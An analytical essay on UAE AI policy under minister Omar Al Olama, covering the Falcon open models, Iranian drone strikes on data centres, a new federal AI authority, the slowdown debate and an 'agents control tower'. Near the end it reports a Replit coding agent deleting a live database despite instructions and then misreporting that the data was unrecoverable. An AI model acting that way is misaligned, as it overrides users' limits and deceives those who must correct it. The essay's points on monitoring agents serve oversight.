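The most serious objection to the plan comes from *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier. It mainly argues that AI makes it easy to write thousands of special cases into a law, including loopholes that no reader would notice, and so gives hereditary rulers finer control. Keeping a human in command does not prevent this, since the human is an official who answers to those rulers. The essay also notes that the plan has precedents. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed an ordinance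 written by ChatGPT in 2023, and Ohio began using AI to revise its administrative law in 2020. It describes the plan's "interactive platforms", where residents could comment on legislation, as the most promising part.

The essay also argues that drafting rarely holds up a law, because reaching agreement takes longer. The UAE's slow progress on federal regulations for self-driving cars fits this, since the government probably had people to draft them.

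### Falcon and the argument over openness

The UAE also builds AI models and releases some of them as open models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run under a licence that may set conditions. The best known are the Falcon family, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

The institute made Falcon 40B, a language model with 40 billion parameters, openly available in May 2023. It also released smaller versions and a large set of training data at the same time, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. At first it wanted a 10% fee from anyone whose commercial use of Falcon earned more than $1 million, but it quickly switched to a more permissive licence, according to *Falcon Ascends*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Faisal Al Bannai, who heads the government council above the institute, decided to give the models away because he thought they would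 bring the UAE credibility and talent. TIME reported that, by some measures, the models were the best open models when they came out, ahead of Meta's and Google's.

That lead was hard to keep because top rankings "come and go", as Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* put it, and holding one takes constant investment. Later versions, such as Falcon Arabic and the low-energy Falcon-E, have narrower aims. Falcon-H1, with 34 billion parameters, came out in May 2025 under the institute's own Falcon LLM License, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Falcon*. The institute says anyone may use, modify or sell Falcon without paying (Technology Innovation Institute's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*).

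In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 announced another open model, K2 Think, which works through problems step by step. Its makers called it the world's most advanced open reasoning model and said it often matched models ten times its size. The UAE now competes largely on efficiency. In February 2026 Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* still described Falcon as central to the country's strategy.

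Open models appeal to smaller countries because a government can download one, run it on its own machines for as long as it likes, and train it further. A government that rents a closed model usually has to send its data to a foreign company, which can raise the price, change the model or cut off access. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, appeared with Al Olama at the New York session and described a medical assistant in Senegal that has to speak Wolof. Meta was giving away its own models at the time, so LeCun was also defending his employer's strategy.

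But a country needs more than a free model to be independent. A Moroccan speaker at a UN meeting in 2026 warned that an open model achieves little without data, computing power and skills (United Nations, *High-Level Strategic Roundtable on Open-Source AI Models*, 2026). Even Falcon relied on Amazon's cloud services for training, according to Axios.

The main argument against open models is that people can misuse them. Warner (2023) reports in *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source* that when Falcon 40B came out, Google and OpenAI were keeping their main models closed, and said they feared that people would use such models to spread misinformation or other dangerous content. A company that runs its own model can watch for abuse, refuse requests and fix faults, but it can do none of this to copies that other people have downloaded. Further training can teach a model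 a language such as Wolof, but it can also teach the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Falcon's models are probably not capable enough for this to matter much, but the argument gets stronger as open models improve. Openness is also hard to reconcile with the UAE's Regulations Lab, where officials can end a trial that goes wrong, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

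### What Al Olama has said about open models

Al Olama has said little about open models himself, and the views of the institute or of other people are easily mistaken for his. Axios wrote in 2023, in its own words, that the national strategy "backs open source AI". Al Olama told Axios that the UAE wanted to provide AI to countries that could not develop their own.

His clearest statement came at the New York session in September 2024. He called Falcon open source and said that the UAE was looking at how to "customize" it for governments unable to build a language model, so that they could run their own AI tools and keep improving them. This argument for access also serves the UAE's diplomacy. These governments would depend less on American or Chinese companies, but they might depend on the UAE's engineers instead. They would still have their copy of the model if relations soured.

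In February 2026 Al Olama moderated a panel at the World Governments Summit where one guest, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, said that "the future is open source". Another guest, Joseph Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, agreed that open models give governments more control over their data. He explained that Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and earns money when customers train and run them on its cloud (World Governments Summit (2026)). Later that month, at a summit in New Delhi, Al Olama praised Prime Minister Narendra Modi for making India a leader in open-source AI and said India's approach could be a model for the Global South, according to NDTV's *UAE Backs India's Transparent AI Push At Delhi Summit*.

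In July 2026 he told a UN meeting in Geneva that AI must be accessible to "the many ... not just the few" to avoid becoming tyrannical, The National (2026) reported. This could be an argument for open models, but cheap access to closed ones might also make AI widely accessible.

In these remarks, Al Olama does not address misuse or the fact that an open model cannot be recalled once it is released. He had warned Brad Smith that a model could help someone create a disease, and releasing such a model openly would be the most dangerous way to share it.

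## From March 2026: data centres, a federal authority and calls to slow AI

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Some later accounts wrongly date the strikes to the first day of the war, which began in February when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, calls it "highly likely" that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, citing the drones' accuracy and a list of "legitimate targets", including American technology companies, that an Iranian news agency published afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon ran work for the US military there.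 Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

Amazon builds each of its cloud regions from separate sites so that customers can keep working if one fails. The UAE region had three, and the drones knocked out two. Water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage, and several large banks and the delivery app Careem reported disruptions. Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore one of the UAE sites or the Bahrain region (Stan, 2026, *UAE minister*).

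In February Al Olama had presented the UAE to the world's companies as a country that "does not choose sides", but this did not protect American data centres there. Hussain writes in *UAE ditches oil for AI to build Global South tech ‘bridge’* that the Revolutionary Guard repeatedly targeted major Emirati data centres during the war.

Al Olama responded on 15 September at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, in San Francisco. Marc Benioff, the company's chief executive, told him that the war had destroyed both data centres Salesforce used for backup in the UAE. Al Olama said such buildings were now critical infrastructure and a target. "Unfortunately they're more important than bridges," he said, because "our whole lives are on these devices". He added that the UAE would change its requirements for data centres and stop promoting their locations.

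Keeping quiet about where data centres are will not achieve much by itself. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes them as sprawling, visible complexes that an attacker can shut down by hitting the cooling units outside. G42 and American firms are building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, which is too large to hide from satellites. New requirements could do more, depending on what they are. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, has suggested that building in the Gulf may mean "missile defense on data centers".

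A cheaper protection is to keep copies of data abroad. Salesforce opened a backup centre outside the UAE, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. But the need for copies abroad weakens the case for "sovereign" AI that Jensen Huang of Nvidia put to Al Olama in 2024. If a government keeps all its data and computing at home, an enemy can disable them by hitting fewer places.

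Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business daily, reported in September that state-backed companies had kept building the Abu Dhabi campus despite the war, after taking measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting. According to the UAE Embassy, advanced American chips arrived in May and the first 500 megawatts were to come online before the end of the year.

### A federal authority for AI and data

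In mid-June Sheikh Mohammed, the prime minister, announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data and put Al Olama in charge of it. The authority reports directly to the cabinet. It merges Al Olama's AI Office, the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator, and the Emirates Data Office, according to *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026).

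The authority will draft laws and strategies on AI and data, and bring federal and local bodies into line with them. It will also manage the government's data platforms and oversee its shared digital services. It will coordinate the spread of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

For almost nine years, Al Olama mostly had to persuade other ministries. Now he runs systems they depend on and can write rules for how they share data, which is probably the biggest change in his job since 2017. The money and the laboratories are still in Abu Dhabi, and Ata lists no power to license a private company's model, inspect its developer or fine anyone, though the authority could propose a law creating such powers.

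The merger creates a conflict of interest. A 2021 law created the Data Office to regulate the use of personal data and to hear complaints from people when companies misuse their data. The office is now part of an authority that is supposed to spread AI through government, which is easier when ministries share more data. An official who finds a privacy problem in one of the authority's projects will have to raise it with the minister who has promised to deliver that project.

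### The speech in Geneva

Al Olama represented the UAE's president at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. The National reported that he asked for AI to be open to "the many" and said the world should spread technological infrastructure more widely and form an independent judiciary, so that institutions like the UN could shape the future of AI. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*, the danger he had in mind was power collecting in a few companies or countries.

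The state news agency's account, carried by Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026), leaves out tyranny and the judiciary. It leads with the UAE's achievements, including a commitment to use agentic AI in 50% of government operations within two years. It also reports that Al Olama asked other countries to move from regulation to "governance of impact and outcomes", and away from a focus on individual models. The Arabic version in Al Bayan adds that success will depend on how much people trust the way AI is used, not only on who owns the most advanced model.

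The two halves of the speech are hard to reconcile. If a few companies might gain tyrannical power through the most advanced models, governments have a reason to watch those models and the companies that train them. But governing outcomes means waiting until that power has had effects. Spreading infrastructure is a better remedy, but it is expensive, and a planned $1 billion data centre in Kenya had fallen through in May, according to DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026).

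Days before he spoke, the UN's scientific panel on AI had warned that the technology was advancing faster than scientists could fully understand it or governments could regulate it, which is also the simplest argument for slowing down.

### The dispute over slowing down

In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI on safety grounds. Peljto (2026) reports in *Al Banai na sajmu AI u Abu Dabiju* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call, while President Trump opposed it. Benioff interviewed Amodei at the same Dreamforce where Al Olama spoke about data centres. Amodei asked the whole industry for more transparency and stronger safety practices, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026). Kelly (2026) writes in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI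 safety is the new big tech battleground* that the leading figures there had reached an impasse.

In a CNBC interview that Al Bayan reported on 8 October, Al Olama said the UAE would not slow AI or ask companies to halt progress, and that obstructing innovation was entirely the wrong way to deal with the technology. He said the global debate had taken a dangerous turn towards pessimism, and described the UAE's position as cautious optimism. On the recent leaks and breaches involving AI laboratories, he said that people greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do and how much effect they have. He accepted that there were risks but dismissed scenarios of grim destruction.

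He then objected to technology companies calling themselves "labs". He said the word wrongly suggests non-profit institutions that work for the public good and carry no liability, when the companies are businesses seeking revenue. He argued that the debate should therefore be about holding them accountable, not about whether the technology is dangerous.

The point about the word is good, and it applies to Amodei's company as much as to any other. But holding companies accountable also involves assessing danger, because a government needs some idea of how much harm a product could do before it can decide what tests to require or how much insurance the maker should carry. Accountability after the event also works badly for the harms Al Olama himself described in 2023 and 2024, such as an engineered disease, because no company could pay for them.

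His claim that AI's abilities are exaggerated is hard to reconcile with measurements by the evaluation group METR. It reports the longest tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put the best model of the day at about an hour on largely software tasks, and found that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace alone, it would have passed six hours by the time Al Olama spoke.

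Agents have also caused real damage. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing, then wrongly said the data could not be recovered. The case supports Al Olama's position on accountability, since a business had sold the agent, but also shows that an agent can do things its maker did not intend.

His case is stronger on AI's effects than on its abilities. A model may pass a hard test and still change little in an office that has not reorganised its work around the model. Companies also exaggerate, in the UAE as well as in California. DW reports that independent researchers thought the performance of K2 Think, the UAE's own open reasoning model, had been overstated.

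Faisal Al Bannai, the presidential adviser who oversees the institute behind the Falcon models, was blunter. At the opening of an AI fair in Abu Dhabi on 6 October, he called talk of a slowdown "bla, bla" and said everyone was going ahead at full steam, Peljto reports. He may be right about what everyone is doing, but that is also the usual reason for wanting an agreement, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. To justify dismissing a slowdown, Al Bannai would have to show that nobody could reach such an agreement or check that it was being kept, which is harder.

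The UAE has financial interests on both sides of the debate over slowing AI. It is investing in Anthropic and Musk's xAI, according to the UAE Embassy, and is building a campus that will pay off only if demand for computing keeps growing. The campus matters more to the country's plans, and a slowdown would directly threaten it.

Al Olama could still accept the transparency and stronger safety practices that Amodei asked for at Dreamforce without agreeing to slow AI, because they are largely ways of holding companies accountable.

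### What UAE law requires

Al Olama also told CNBC that the UAE already had proactive AI rules that did not restrict innovation, and that it was the only country in the world to apply rules of this kind. They ensured, he said, that the technology did not get out of control or spread misinformation. The UAE has no general AI law. These are the main rules that apply to AI across the country or in part of it:

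| Rule | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics guidelines (2022) and AI charter (2024) | Principles such as safety, privacy and human oversight | Nobody |
| Personal data law (2021) | Consent, and a right to object to automated decisions | Most private companies, but not government bodies |
| Cybercrime law (2021) | Hacking, false news and the bots that spread it | Everyone |
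| Regulation 10 (2023) | Personal data in autonomous systems | Companies in Dubai's international financial centre |
| Dubai's self-driving vehicle law (2023) | Licences and liability for accidents | Operators in Dubai |
| Child digital safety law (2025) | Protection of children online | Digital platforms and internet providers |

The documents on AI in general are voluntary, and the binding ones cover particular uses or data, which is consistent with Al Olama's preference for regulating uses. None requires developers to test a powerful model before releasing it, so they seem unlikely to keep the technology from getting out of control. The personal data law is also weaker than it looks, because companies don't have to comply until six months after the government issues detailed regulations, which it had not done by early 2025.

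The UAE's rules impose few requirements on companies that train AI models, but people who use a model to publish something can face prison. The cybercrime law sets a minimum sentence of one year for spreading false news, and it also covers reports that contradict official statements. Another restriction, which may well be good policy, bans children under 15 from social media. The UAE is the first Arab country to introduce such a ban, The National reports.

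Al Olama's claim that the UAE is alone is wrong. Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI governance in 2019 and has added to it since. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI without penalties for companies. Britain chose in 2023 to leave AI to its existing regulators, each in its own field, which is close to what he recommends. The UAE's licensed trials are unusual for their speed and the cabinet's direct role, and he could fairly have cited those features instead.

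### Surveillance and the courts

Rights groups object more to the UAE state than to the AI rules it applies. In *UAE: Sweeping Legal 'Reforms' Deepen Repression* (2022), Human Rights Watch argued that the cybercrime law and a new penal code kept limits on free speech and widened some of them. For *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016), Marczak and Scott-Railton of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab examined the phone of the Emirati human rights campaigner Ahmed Mansoor. They found an attempt to install spyware made for governments and thought the UAE government was the likely operator. In 2018, a UAE court sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison over social media posts.

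The government denies spying of this kind. When newspapers reported in 2021 that clients of the same spyware company had selected journalists and activists as targets, the UAE's foreign ministry called the allegations against it "categorically false".

AI makes this sort of surveillance much cheaper, although spyware on one man's phone is not itself AI. A state can collect more calls, messages and camera footage than its officers could review, and software can now search all of it. In most countries, a regulator or court can order the government to stop. The UAE's data law exempts government bodies, so the Data Office could do little about them even before it joined Al Olama's authority.

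The courts are no stronger a check. Judges are independent under the constitution, but Gabriela Knaul, then the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, reported in 2015 that the executive controlled the judicial system in practice. In Geneva, Al Olama asked for an independent judiciary in the context of international institutions, but critics in the UAE need one too.

The war gave a recent example of why outside scrutiny matters. DW reported that the investigative group Bellingcat had found evidence suggesting that UAE authorities repeatedly downplayed or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes. A government that misrepresents strike damage might also misrepresent the failure of an AI project, which would be much easier to hide.

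### Autonomous weapons and government agents

On 14 October, Al Olama warned about autonomous weapons and said the major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*). He had raised the danger of AI-powered drones in 2023, and the UAE had since come under drone attack. He therefore wants rivals to reach the kind of agreement on weapons that Al Bannai had dismissed for AI development eight days earlier.

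The UAE has been more hesitant in its diplomacy. When a UN General Assembly committee voted in November 2023 on the first resolution about autonomous weapons, 164 countries supported it and the UAE was one of eight that abstained. The resolution only expressed concern and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Abu Dhabi's state arms group, EDGE, makes drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they attack, so limits on autonomous weapons would apply to the UAE's own products too.

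An agreement would also have to specify which systems it covers. Shahed drones generally fly to coordinates that someone sets before launch, so a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not have protected the data centres. Kahn notes reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments and to identify targets in its strikes on Iran. A person may still approve each strike in such a system, but the AI's output affects what information that person sees.

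The next day Sky News Arabia reported that the UAE had revealed an "agents control tower" to track AI decisions. Al Olama described the country's approach to agentic AI as balancing wider use with high standards of governance, responsibility and protection for individuals. It makes sense to build a central monitor before agents are used in half of all government operations. The monitor would need a record of each step an agent takes and the data it uses, and someone with the authority to stop the agent. People would also need a way to appeal decisions about their visas or benefits to a human outside the department concerned.

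The Replit agent gave its user false information after deleting the database, so the control tower cannot rely on what agents report about themselves. An agent working for a UAE ministry should also have no access to the tower's settings or records, and the officials who run the tower should test it by trying to bypass it themselves.
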